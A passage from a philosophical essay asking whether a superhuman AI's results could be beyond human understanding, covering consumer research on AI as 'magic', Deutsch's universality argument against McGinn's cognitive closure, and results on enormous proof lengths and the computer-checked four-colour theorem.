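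| 1,006 consumers, split into two groups | Preferring AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 |
| | Preferring AI for tasks that don't (1–7) | +0.08 |

Their explanation is that AI seems magical to people who know little about it, which fills them with awe and makes them want it. The data only partly support this. Among the 1,006 US residents, seeing AI as magical accounts for between 0.01 and 0.03 of the 0.10-point drop. Among the 1,000 online participants, magic and awe together could account for the whole effect, but the effect was very small, since knowledge explained about half of one per cent of the variation in readiness to adopt AI.

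The last experiment in the table is the most interesting for the third premise. Tully and colleagues paired tasks from the same line of work, such as writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts for a news outlet. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks like the editorial and less keen on it for tasks like fact-checking. The proposed reason is that AI seems magical when it does something that people thought required a human quality. If you believe that only a creature with a sense of humour can tell which jokes are funny, a program that can do it will seem to have done the impossible. A calculator doesn't seem magical in this way, because hardly anyone believes that multiplication requires a human quality. This explanation fits Lamont's account of conjuring very well, but it remains an inference because Tully and colleagues do not report magic ratings for that experiment.

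The people who knew less about AI found it more magical, but they also rated it as less capable and feared it more.

Tully and colleagues measured knowledge and did not try to change it, so their results can't show that teaching people about AI would make it seem less magical to them. Perhaps people who enjoy the mystery are less inclined to learn about AI. The ratings are also hard to use as evidence about machines, because the statements were about "artificial intelligence" in general and nobody had to judge a particular result. Participants may have been thinking of a chatbot they had used, or of a film such as *The Matrix*.

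### The machine or its publicity?

Companies have reasons to encourage the second kind of answer. Tully and colleagues suggest that marketing to people who know little about AI may benefit from "an aura of magic", but warn against exploiting them. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) acknowledges in its discussion questions that such marketing may lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) also blames the vocabulary, reporting that a privacy centre at Georgetown University gave up the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 2022 because they often mislead the public.

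Some enthusiasts have gone well beyond advertising and described AI in religious terms. The engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church for the worship of a godhead based on AI, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil has written that intelligence will eventually fill the universe with spirit. Both were making forecasts about machines that did not exist, not reacting to results they could not explain.

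Campolo and Crawford think the talk of magic is more than salesmanship. They use the term *enchanted determinism* for talk that presents neural networks as beyond present scientific understanding yet able to detect people's identities, emotions and characters. They argue that it takes hold when the systems succeed, at least by their makers' own measures, rather than when advertising has to cover up a failure.

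Campolo and Crawford's main example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. The network was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, while human judges were right 61 and 54 per cent of the time. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive or interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that beating one group of online workers shows little about human abilities in general, and that the study gives accuracy figures in place of a causal explanation. People also choose their own pictures for a dating site, so the network may have used hairstyle, glasses and camera angle as well as the shape of the face. The impression of superhuman insight came at least as much from Wang and Kosinski's interpretation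 as from the network itself.

Publicity doesn't explain every mention of magic. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told an interviewer that deep learning was "still a kind of magic" because nobody really knew why it worked so well on images and speech. Ali Rahimi, then at Google, criticized the field's methods as alchemy. Both remarks are about a missing theory, which would be missing even without any advertising. Roughly, a mystery comes from publicity if a company could remove it by publishing its training data and error rates, and from the system itself if experts with full access to it are still puzzled.

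Campolo and Crawford would probably reply that the effect on the public is the same, because in both cases the makers can ask, "How could we have known?" In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) likewise describe talk of magic as a way for developers to avoid legal or moral responsibility. The worry seems reasonable, and it applies to real gaps in knowledge as well as invented ones. A bank can be answerable for a loan decision that nobody can explain. But the worry is about who should take the blame, and a critic can raise it even if no customer feels awe.

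In *Is Artificial Intelligence Magic?*, the anthropologists Thomas and Veldhuis write that magic, in anthropology, tends to involve manipulating symbols to bring about a physical change, and getting an ideal result without cost or effort. They compare predictive policing to a practice of the Zande of north-central Africa, who fed poison to a chicken and took its survival or death as the answer to a question of justice. They also report an objection by M. C. Elish and danah boyd that equating AI with magic plays down the labour and resources that go into AI.

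The comparison with the Zande helps explain authority, since oracles and risk scores both help officials decide what happens to people. It has little to do with astonishment, because a Zande judge who regularly relied on the oracle was presumably no more amazed by it than a modern judge is by a risk score. A machine can therefore be called magical in this sense whether or not it puzzles anyone.

### Why the feeling wears off

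Lamont notes that we take for granted technologies our ancestors would have considered magical. Yet conjurors still astonish audiences with centuries-old tricks, even though books have revealed their methods since the sixteenth century. Spectators now suspect sleeves, trapdoors, mirrors and misdirection, so conjurors roll up their sleeves and invent new methods.

Lamont's account of the experience suggests why an aeroplane becomes boring when a levitation does not. People who see an aeroplane fly every week stop believing that heavy things cannot fly, so the sight no longer contradicts what they believe. People who watch a levitation still believe that people can't float, because they know it was a trick. The same trick, done well enough, can contradict that belief again next year.

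In this respect a superhuman machine would be like the aeroplane. Its results would be real, so its users would have good reason to change their minds about what is possible, even without understanding how the machine worked. Their wonder at results of that kind would then fade. A machine that kept producing new kinds of result might astonish people for much longer, because each new kind would contradict a belief they still held.

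People could also become so used to this that nothing the machine did would surprise them. They would stop wondering at it, but they would also be less able to notice when it was wrong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns of a similar problem that may already be happening. People tend to treat whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as their own knowledge, and the easier the answers are to get, the more deeply they will believe they understand. The machine would not look magical to such users, even if they could not explain anything it did.

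## Can human beings understand anything that can be explained?

The second premise of the three-step argument is that no human can explain what no human could have produced. This will often be true for a while, because explanations take time. It can be permanently true only if a machine can understand something that people can't, however well the machine teaches them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such things exist. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, holds that people can understand anything that can be explained. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn have all argued that some truths are, or may be, permanently beyond human understanding.

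### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. "But that cannot be so," Deutsch answered, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*.

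Deutsch's reasons start with computers. Fifty years ago, a washing machine had circuits that could only run a washing machine. Today it has a general-purpose chip because, as Deutsch says in Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, programming such a chip became cheaper than building special circuits. The chip is *universal*, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch adds that no physical object, and so no brain, can perform a computation outside this range.

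Deutsch then argues that our brains are universal as well. It follows that an alien or a machine could be faster than we are, or remember more, but could not run a kind of program that our brains cannot run. We can make up for the differences in speed and memory with tools, as people did with pencil and paper long before they had computers. Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

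Rees might answer that the aliens have some special organ of thought, so that extra speed and memory would not help us. Deutsch considers this possibility in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that such an organ would work by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and give a person the missing ability. This may be right, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because magic in the strong sense depends on what people can be taught, and Deutsch's device would have to be surgically fitted.

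The remaining difference between minds is their knowledge, which Deutsch calls software. People can acquire new knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. He thinks this ability has no limit, and says in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024) that "We can get to any idea." Biological evolution is more restricted, because every step has to produce a living creature. Bombardier beetles could evolve a boiling spray because squirting even cold water at an enemy is better than nothing. But in Naval's earlier interview *David Deutsch* (2023), Deutsch points out that no other species has evolved the ability to make a campfire, though many would find it useful, because a partly working campfire is no use. People can make one because they can think of the whole campfire at once.

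Deutsch argues that claiming a few things are beyond us, however much speed, memory or learning we have, is the same as claiming that the world is not explicable. He calls this "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". If we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, he says, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone, the goddess whose yearly stay in the underworld was supposed to cause winter.

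In a later chapter of the book, Deutsch applies the same idea to machines. His "guess" is that every true artificial intelligence would be a person, a "general-purpose explainer" like us, and would become one in a single jump. He assumes only "tentatively" that there are no further levels. He also said in the 2024 interview that nobody can prove anything about such machines without a theory of what they are. He is sure of his conclusion about Rees's aliens, but it rests on a conjecture about what explaining is.

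Deutsch's conclusion also covers only what people could do. He told Naval that humanity might miss a solution that was within easy reach. So he can accept that a machine's results might stay magical in the middle sense for centuries if people made bad choices about what to learn.

### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky divides the questions people ask into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they never will. He thinks the existence of such limits is a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology, because a brain whose structure makes it good at some things must, for the same reason, be bad at others. The psychologist Steven Pinker added in 1997 that natural selection strongly disfavours abilities that use resources without helping an organism reproduce. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children, so it would be surprising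 if they had evolved brains that could.

Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure, which determines what it can represent, so there will be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". This argument doesn't depend on evolution. He dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. If Fodor is right, a superhuman machine will have blind spots too, though not necessarily all of ours, and people might understand some things that it could not.

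Nagel was more cautious in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asked readers to imagine people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. Relativity would still be true if everyone were like that. Nagel saw no reason why there could not be beings who stood to us as we stand to those people. His example shows that the idea of truths beyond our understanding makes sense, but not that we actually have such limits.

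The most detailed case for limits on human understanding is McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property, or to a theory about it, if that mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp the property or theory. Other types of mind may still be able to grasp it. A monkey may understand things that a rat cannot, and humans may understand things that a monkey cannot.

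McGinn thinks humans cannot understand the property of the brain that produces consciousness, which he calls P. Through introspection, we are aware of our experiences but not of how they depend on the brain. When we examine the brain, we perceive things laid out in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems able to explain why anything is felt. We might instead try to infer P from what we observe, as scientists inferred molecules. McGinn replies that people arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining ordinary objects made very small, and that inferences from observing the brain will likewise lead us only to more physical properties, not to P.

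McGinn insists that there is nothing supernatural about P. He holds that some science explains consciousness as unremarkably as ours explains how the liver makes bile, but that we are unable to learn it. This is a good answer to Deutsch's comparison with Persephone. In McGinn's example, armadillos cannot learn elementary arithmetic, yet arithmetic is not supernatural. Saying that no human can explain something is different from saying that nothing can explain it. Deutsch can treat the two claims as the same only if he has already shown that people can follow any explanation that some other mind can, which is the point in dispute.

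Deutsch's complaint has more force against people who appeal to limits on human understanding to protect a particular claim. Someone who says that a machine's advice is sound for reasons beyond human understanding could say the same of bad advice. That is a reason to distrust such claims, but not to think that human understanding has no limits.

McGinn writes in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not remove the closure he describes. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Fodor, summarising McGinn's view in the London Review of Books' *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, wrote that either we are not smart enough for the problem or we are "smart in the wrong way". So a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and be unable to understand exactly the same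 things. To understand what people never could, it would have to form concepts in some way that people can't, and being more intelligent than any human doesn't guarantee that.

### Following every step

Even if Deutsch is right that a brain can run any program, it doesn't follow that the person will understand what the program does. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and returns another by three rules:

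A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

The third rule applies when neither number is zero. A careful child can work out that A(2, 3) is 9 by applying the rules 44 times, but may well not notice that whenever the first number is 2, the answer is twice the second number plus 3. Someone who has noticed this can give A(2, 50) immediately and explain why the pattern holds. The child can compute the function without understanding this part of it.

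Another participant imagines explaining to their kindergarten self what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols correctly, so no single operation would have been too hard. But he would have had "no idea why he'd be doing any of it", and if he had forgotten a step he could not have worked it out again. The philosopher John Searle made a related point with a thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man would not understand Chinese even if the room as a whole did.

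A defender of Deutsch replies in the discussion that Deutsch never equated computing with explaining. The book supports this, since Deutsch first discusses differences of "computational repertoire" and then asks separately whether some qualitative difference might remain. But this defence leaves his claim about explanation with less support. Mathematicians have good reason to believe that computation has a widest possible range, because several very different definitions of it, proposed in the 1930s, turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Nobody has a comparable definition of explanation, so without the result about computers, Deutsch's claim that explanation also has a widest range, and that we already have it, is an analogy.

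Another objection in the discussion is that a truly universal computer would have unlimited memory, which no brain has. One participant says, "There's no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity." Deutsch's answer, which he gave to Walker about his laptop, is that a finite machine behaves just like a universal one until it runs out of space, and in ordinary use it doesn't run out. People can also add storage by writing on more paper. This is a fair reply about storage, but a notebook doesn't increase how much its owner can keep in mind at once, and some explanations may be too long for anyone to take in.

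Patel raised a harder objection when he asked why people differ so much if they can all explain anything. He cited a national survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to total a bank deposit slip or find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could come up with the theory of quantum computing.

Deutsch said yes, in principle. Some people have brain damage that would need repair, but he argued that brain damage can't explain a quarter of the population, so the obstacle must be software. He compared the problem to learning Mandarin. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak it and has a suitable brain, but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. He thinks people who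 can't read a driving licence are in something like a foreign culture, and would have to learn a great deal of ours before they got to quantum computers.

Patel objected that the IQ scores of identical twins brought up in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which is easy to explain if the differences are in the hardware. Deutsch replied that a correlation doesn't show how the genes have their effect. Perhaps, he suggested, adults respond without realising it to something in a child's appearance.

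The survey is weak evidence for Patel's side. According to its own report, a quarter of the lowest group were immigrants who may have been just learning English, and many others had left school early. The twin studies are better evidence that people differ by nature in how easily they learn, but they don't show that slow learners have a limit on what they can understand. The weakness in Deutsch's answer is that his only test for telling missing software from unsuitable hardware is how many people are affected. If a healthy adult studied quantum computing for thirty years and got nowhere, Deutsch could always say that the person lacked some background knowledge or did not really want to understand it.

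Whether an AI would appear magical in the strong sense doesn't depend on the answer to Patel's question, because one human who understands is enough to rule it out. But if some people can understand more than others, it is harder to believe that nothing could understand more than the cleverest people do.

### Does anyone understand quantum mechanics?

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that McGinn conflates two kinds of failure. People are *representationally* closed to something if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically* closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them. Neither implies the other. For example, people had an excellent grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, even though it falsely held that the sun goes round the earth.

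McGinn concludes that the true theory of consciousness is out of reach, which is a claim about the first kind. According to Vlerick and Boudry, all his evidence is about the second. He reports that the head spins and that nothing we can imagine finding in the brain would remove the mystery. But science has often gone on while people remained bewildered. They also quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who complained in a 1991 review of McGinn that someone who announces the outer limits of our powers should at least "take a peek" at the concepts that scientists have developed.

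Their main example is quantum mechanics. The theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, which they describe as being in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can truly grasp this, but physicists can still write down the equations and predict experimental results with extreme accuracy.

This works well as an answer to McGinn, but it is much less reassuring to someone who worries about magic in the strong sense. Suppose a machine gave people a theory that they could use and test forever but that no one would ever grasp. They would not be representationally closed to its subject, but they would be nearly in the position that the strong sense describes. Whether they were fully in that position would depend on what it takes to grasp a theory.

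If understanding requires a mental picture, people fail to understand much of ordinary mathematics. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can visualise a tesseract the way they can visualise a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners it has. Dragging a square in a new direction makes a cube, with four corners at the start and four at the end. Dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract, with 8 + 8 = 16 corners. The tesseract has 32 edges, because the cube has 12 at the start and 12 at the end, and its moving corners trace out 8 more. A person who follows this knows why there are 32 edges, and it would be odd to say that they don't understand it just because they can't picture the shape.

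Parts of quantum mechanics become clear in a similar way. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle states that a particle's position and momentum can't both be sharply defined, which sounds like a decree. Boudry and colleagues point out that it is mostly a fact about waves. To make a wave that is confined to a short stretch, one has to add together waves of many different lengths. If Δx is the spread in position and Δk the spread in wavenumber (which is larger for shorter waves), then for any wave

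Δx Δk ≥ ½.

In quantum theory, a particle's momentum p is its wavenumber k multiplied by a constant, ħ. Multiplying both sides of the wave inequality Δx Δk ≥ 1/2 by ħ therefore gives Heisenberg's formula, Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2. Only the link between momentum and waves is specific to quantum theory, and a student who has plucked a string and watched ripples already has some feeling for the rest.

Boudry and colleagues think that people generally come to understand strange theories by comparing them with something familiar, finding where the comparison fails, and trying another. The new idea can then serve as the familiar one for something stranger. Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Newton had earlier explained by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Physics students begin by trusting the mathematics. Experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before they can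 say why.

Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics, and physicists who can all do the calculations still disagree about what the theory says the world is like. Deutsch believes it describes many parallel universes, and told John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "they're real – get over it". Rees also treats the theory as something people understand, since he uses it as his example of what a chimpanzee can't. Vlerick and Boudry, however, suggest that perhaps nobody can grasp it. People who agree on every prediction of a theory can evidently disagree about whether they understand it, so a dispute over whether a machine's theory was magical in the strong sense might be just as hard to resolve.

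### Tools and colleagues

McGinn writes about what a type of mind can do. Boudry and colleagues object that scientists never work with their minds alone. Nobody can see ultraviolet light or hear ultrasound unaided, but nobody concludes that these are closed to us, because instruments turn them into something we can see or hear. Writing, mathematics, computers and other people extend thought in the same way. Physicists collectively understand the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single physicist understands every detail.

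To show how wrong a pessimist could be, they imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens report that human beings will never understand curved space-time because their brains evolved to deal with middle-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. Human brains have not changed much since then, yet physicists now teach curved space-time to students. The thought experiment is an effective reply to Pinker because it shows that we cannot infer what people will understand from what their ancestors needed.

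Tools may not extend thought in the way they extend the senses. An X-ray photograph is useful because it produces an image that ordinary eyes can see. A tool for thinking would similarly have to produce something that an ordinary mind can understand. A climate model does this reasonably well. No one could do its calculations by hand, but the scientists who built it know what the equations stand for and why they include them. If a machine's theory used concepts that could not be translated into human ones at all, a faster computer would only produce more of the theory's consequences, without helping people understand it.

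Sharing the work among many people also requires that the subject can be divided into pieces that individuals can understand, and that somebody understands how the pieces fit together. The Higgs boson meets both requirements. Pessimists could say that everything we have understood so far meets them because we could not have understood anything that didn't.

Arguments from the success of science generally have this difficulty, because a truth that people can't even think of would leave no trace in the history of science. Boudry and colleagues draw an "optimistic meta-induction" from the many theories, such as the motion of the earth, that seemed absurd at first and now seem natural. Those theories can show that people have overcome many apparent limits, but not how many real ones they have failed to notice.

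Boudry and colleagues accept that there may be limits, but expect progress to get slower and more expensive without ever having to stop. They want those who believe in permanent mysteries to show that no possible combination of people and tools, including tools not yet invented, would ever help. This is a demanding standard. It is reasonable to apply it to McGinn, who later called the bond between mind and brain "an ultimate mystery" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*), but less reasonable to apply it to someone who, like Nagel, says only that permanent mysteries might exist.

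### Are we the chimpanzees?

Nearly everyone who believes in cognitive closure appeals to a comparison with animals. The comparison with chimpanzees is persuasive because they are clever and closely related to us, yet cannot learn physics. If a small difference in brains can keep them from understanding quantum theory, a further difference might keep us from understanding something else.

Monkeys differ from us in an important way, as Dennett noticed, because they can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and so aren't baffled by them. We are baffled by consciousness because we understand the question well enough to be bothered. In a later book, which Boudry and colleagues quote, Dennett adds that anyone who states a question people supposedly can't answer has already given them a subject to investigate.

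The philosopher Uriah Kriegel made a stricter version of this point in 2003. We can understand a problem without knowing its solution, but he thinks it is incoherent to suppose that we could understand a problem and be unable, even in principle, to understand what would count as its solution. For example, if you understand the question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, you know what it would mean for the answer to be yes.

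McGinn had already tried to describe a mind for which this fails. He imagines creatures whose ideas are all copies of things they have perceived. They could see water freeze and wonder why, but they could never form the idea of an atom, so the physical world would always mystify them. He adds that children are often in this position for a time. Andrew Wiles was ten when he read Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book and understood it, but he could not then have followed the proof he completed some thirty years later. Kriegel may be right that anyone who understands a question has some idea of what an answer would be, but a person can have that idea and still be far from able to follow the answer.

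Wiles could learn, however, and language helps people learn. A person who doesn't follow an explanation can say which part was unclear, and the teacher can try again with an example, a diagram or a new word. People can also write down what they have learned so that the next generation starts further on. Nobody can explain to a chimpanzee what an electron is, so we can infer little from its failure to understand electrons about how people would do with a superhuman teacher.

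Deutsch goes further and doubts that even the chimpanzee's brain is the obstacle. He told Sam Harris, in an exchange reproduced on Quotewise, that surgeons with fine enough instruments might one day implant ideas in a chimpanzee that would let it create knowledge as people do. He explained to Patel that this would mean changing the brain neuron by neuron, and that it would be highly immoral because it would create a person in deficient hardware. Patel wondered whether animals might already have limited creativity, since a cat that climbs on a worktop and leaps at a door handle seems to have formed a theory about doors and tested it. Deutsch thought that very sophisticated inherited programs could explain the cat's behavior, and that the important difference from people was that cats don't tell stories.

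Whether or not Deutsch is right about cats, the main disagreement is over whether there could be a level of understanding above the human one. McGinn's sequence of rat, monkey and human suggests that there could be. Deutsch believes that there isn't one. Boudry and colleagues put forward a similar possibility, that other animals are limited as an adding machine is limited, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, as a universal computer can. Once a machine is universal, a better one can only be faster or larger. Language makes this idea more plausible, since a language in which people can define new terms has no obvious limit. But Nagel's people with a mental age of nine have language too, so anyone who thinks that they could never understand relativity must think that language is not enough. Deutsch would presumably reject that view of them, since he told Naval that "children are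 universal".

Comparing chimpanzees with humans is therefore a poor guide to how we would compare with a superhuman machine. Slow human learners are a better guide, but the evidence from them is mixed. Many people never learn relativity, but hardly any of them have had years of excellent teaching.

### Why no example can settle it

A believer in closure can't explain a truth to show that it is beyond human understanding, because the explanation would show that it isn't. Pointing towards something unexplained, as McGinn points towards consciousness, shows only that nobody understands it yet. Lord Kelvin could have pointed to life with as much confidence. Some arguments hold that certain truths must be beyond us because a finite brain can't hold a long enough statement of them, but those concern length, and McGinn's property P might be quite simple.

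The optimists have the opposite problem, because no number of things people have come to understand shows that they can understand everything. People also can't inspect all possible ideas to see whether there are any they can't think of. A participant in the LessWrong discussion remarks that if there is something a human can't think of, then a human can't think of it, and "all we can do is notice confusion".

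A superhuman machine could not settle the question by announcing that one of its results was beyond us. Its users could not tell whether this was true, or whether the machine was a bad teacher or had some reason to withhold the explanation. A long record would be more informative. Suppose the machine had taught people every other subject with great success, predictions from its unexplained theory kept coming true, and the best students had failed to follow the theory for fifty years. It would then be very reasonable to believe in closure, although someone might still come to understand the theory later.

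Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine a future model that had solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would take this as convincing evidence of general intelligence. If the model's account satisfied every other machine but no physicist could make sense of it, Deutsch could say that the physicists needed more time, or that an account nobody can follow is not an explanation. In the second case, the claim that people can understand anything that can be explained would be true only by his definition of "explained", and the physicists would be just as puzzled.

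## What if the explanation is too long for anyone to read?

Deutsch treats differences in speed and memory as unimportant, since people can make up for them with tools. Yet a schoolchild might be able to follow every step of an explanation that is still useless because nobody would live long enough to finish it. Logicians have studied this problem since the 1930s in mathematical proofs, whose length they can measure exactly. They have shown that some short theorems have only enormous proofs. Computer scientists later found that people can sometimes check such a proof without reading it.

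### Short statements, enormous proofs

A formal system is an exact language with a fixed list of axioms and rules. A proof in the system is a string of symbols, and a computer can check whether a string proves a given statement. The standard system for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction.

Suppose the length of a statement put a limit on the length of its shortest proof. There would then be some function f, which a computer could calculate, such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols. The function could grow as fast as you like. Calude and Staiger (2022), in *Long and short proofs*, show that it still can't exist, because a computer could use it as follows:

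1. Take any statement, count its symbols, and calculate f(n).
2. List every string of fewer than f(n) symbols. There are only finitely many.
3. Check whether any string on the list proves the statement.
4. If one does, answer "provable". If none does, answer "not provable".

The second answer would be correct, because a provable statement would have had a proof on the list. The computer could therefore decide whether any given statement was provable. But logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for a consistent system that contains ordinary arithmetic. So for any computable f, even one as steep as 10^(10^n), some theorem's shortest proof is longer than the limit f sets.

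Published proofs leave out many steps, which makes them look shorter than they are. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) quotes the logician Gottlob Frege, who complained about this in 1893 and wrote that the length of a proof "ought not to be measured by the yard". But leaving out steps doesn't get round the result. If there were a computable limit on how much a proof grows when someone fills in the gaps, then a computable limit on the length of abbreviated proofs would give one for full proofs, and full proofs have no such limit.

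Calude and Staiger give an example of a short truth with an enormous proof. Their sentence states that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than N symbols, where N is larger than 10^80, roughly the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe. If the sentence had a proof that short, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. It can be proved by checking every string of fewer than N symbols and showing that none is a proof of it. But that proof has at least N symbols, so nobody could write it down, even with one symbol on each particle.

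But the last paragraph gave a good reason to believe the sentence. That reason is short because it uses an extra assumption, that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

That example is artificial, but enormous proofs also occur in Presburger arithmetic, a much simpler system that has addition but no multiplication. A computer can in principle decide every statement in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes a 1974 result by Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin about how long this can take. For some constant c, there are statements of n symbols that any method needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps to decide, and the shortest proofs can be about as long. When cn is 9, the bound is 2^512, or about 10^154. The theorem concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't establish Rabin's conclusion that short sentences would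 "very often, perhaps even almost always" have impractically long proofs. Mathematicians also don't choose their questions at random, and Dean and Naibo leave open whether the questions people ask are easier or harder than average.

A long proof need not be deep. Calude and Staiger cite a theorem by Juris Hartmanis that some infinite families of "trivially true" statements require proofs as long as those of the hardest theorems, even though a simple program can recognise the statements as true.

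### How a new idea shortens a proof

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable amount. He compared a series of systems in which the first is about whole numbers, the second adds sets of whole numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem has a proof of s steps in one system but needs more than f(s) steps in the system just below it.

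Gödel never published a proof. Others proved versions that count symbols instead of steps, and in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, Buss (1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own version for the usual way of writing arithmetic. Buss also confirmed the stronger result that infinitely many theorems all have proofs within the same fixed number of steps in the higher system, while no fixed number is enough for all of them in the lower one.

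The philosopher George Boolos's "curious inference" shows where the saving comes from. It has five premises. Two state that 1 has some property D, and that whenever a number has D, so does the next. The other three define a function f, which grows about as fast as the Ackermann function. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. The obvious proof is that 1 has D, so 2 has D, so 3 has D, and so on up to f(5, 5). Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) report in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* that in the kind of first-order logic that automatic provers use, every proof needs roughly f(5, 5) steps, too many to write down in this universe.

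A much shorter proof uses the idea of an *inductive* property, which is one that 1 has and that always passes from a number to the next. D is inductive by the first two premises. Reasoning about how f works, without calculating its value, shows that f(5, 5) has every inductive property, so it has D. This argument cannot be written in first-order logic, which has no way to express "every property". Once someone supplies the definition of "inductive", automatic provers finish the proof in milliseconds. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that people had to provide only suitable shorthand definitions, and that the programs found the intermediate results themselves.

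So someone faced with an unreadably long proof may need a new definition rather than more time. This counts against the second premise of the three-step argument, which holds that people can't explain what they could not have produced. A machine that could find a proof too long for people to read might also find the concept that makes it short, and teach it to them.

However, Gödel's result doesn't guarantee that such a concept always exists. Adopting the theorem itself as a new axiom also shortens its proof, to one line, but explains nothing. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) describes a theorem of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski that adding almost any new axiom to arithmetic shortens some proofs by more than any computable amount. People need a shorter proof from assumptions they have some reason to believe.

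### Four colours and a computer

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Their strategy is easy to describe. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list. For each arrangement on the list, they showed that one could replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original map. This contradicts the assumption that the original needed five.

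The list contained well over a thousand arrangements. A computer took about 1,200 hours to check them, and nobody has checked them all by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof changed the meaning of the word "proof". He thought a proof had to be convincing, possible to write out formally, and *surveyable*, meaning that a human mathematician could read it through and take it in. Appel and Haken's proof wasn't surveyable. People believed a crucial part of it because a computer had run for a long time and reported success, which Tymoczko considered a kind of experimental evidence. If he was right, mathematicians knew the theorem partly from experience and not by reasoning alone.

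Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martians. Their greatest mathematician, Simon, proves many results in the normal way, but then begins to announce that some proofs are too long to write out and that he has checked them himself. The other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they trust Simon so much that they accept the rest under the heading "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that "by computer" had the same logical form as "Simon says". The difference, he thought, was that we have good evidence that computers are reliable.

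Several philosophers and mathematicians replied in 1980. Paul Teller argued that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, Appel and Haken had a new way of checking proofs, not a new kind of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematics had always depended partly on experience, since anyone who relies on a long calculation has to trust that whoever did it made no mistakes. E. R. Swart added that computers, unlike people, don't get tired.

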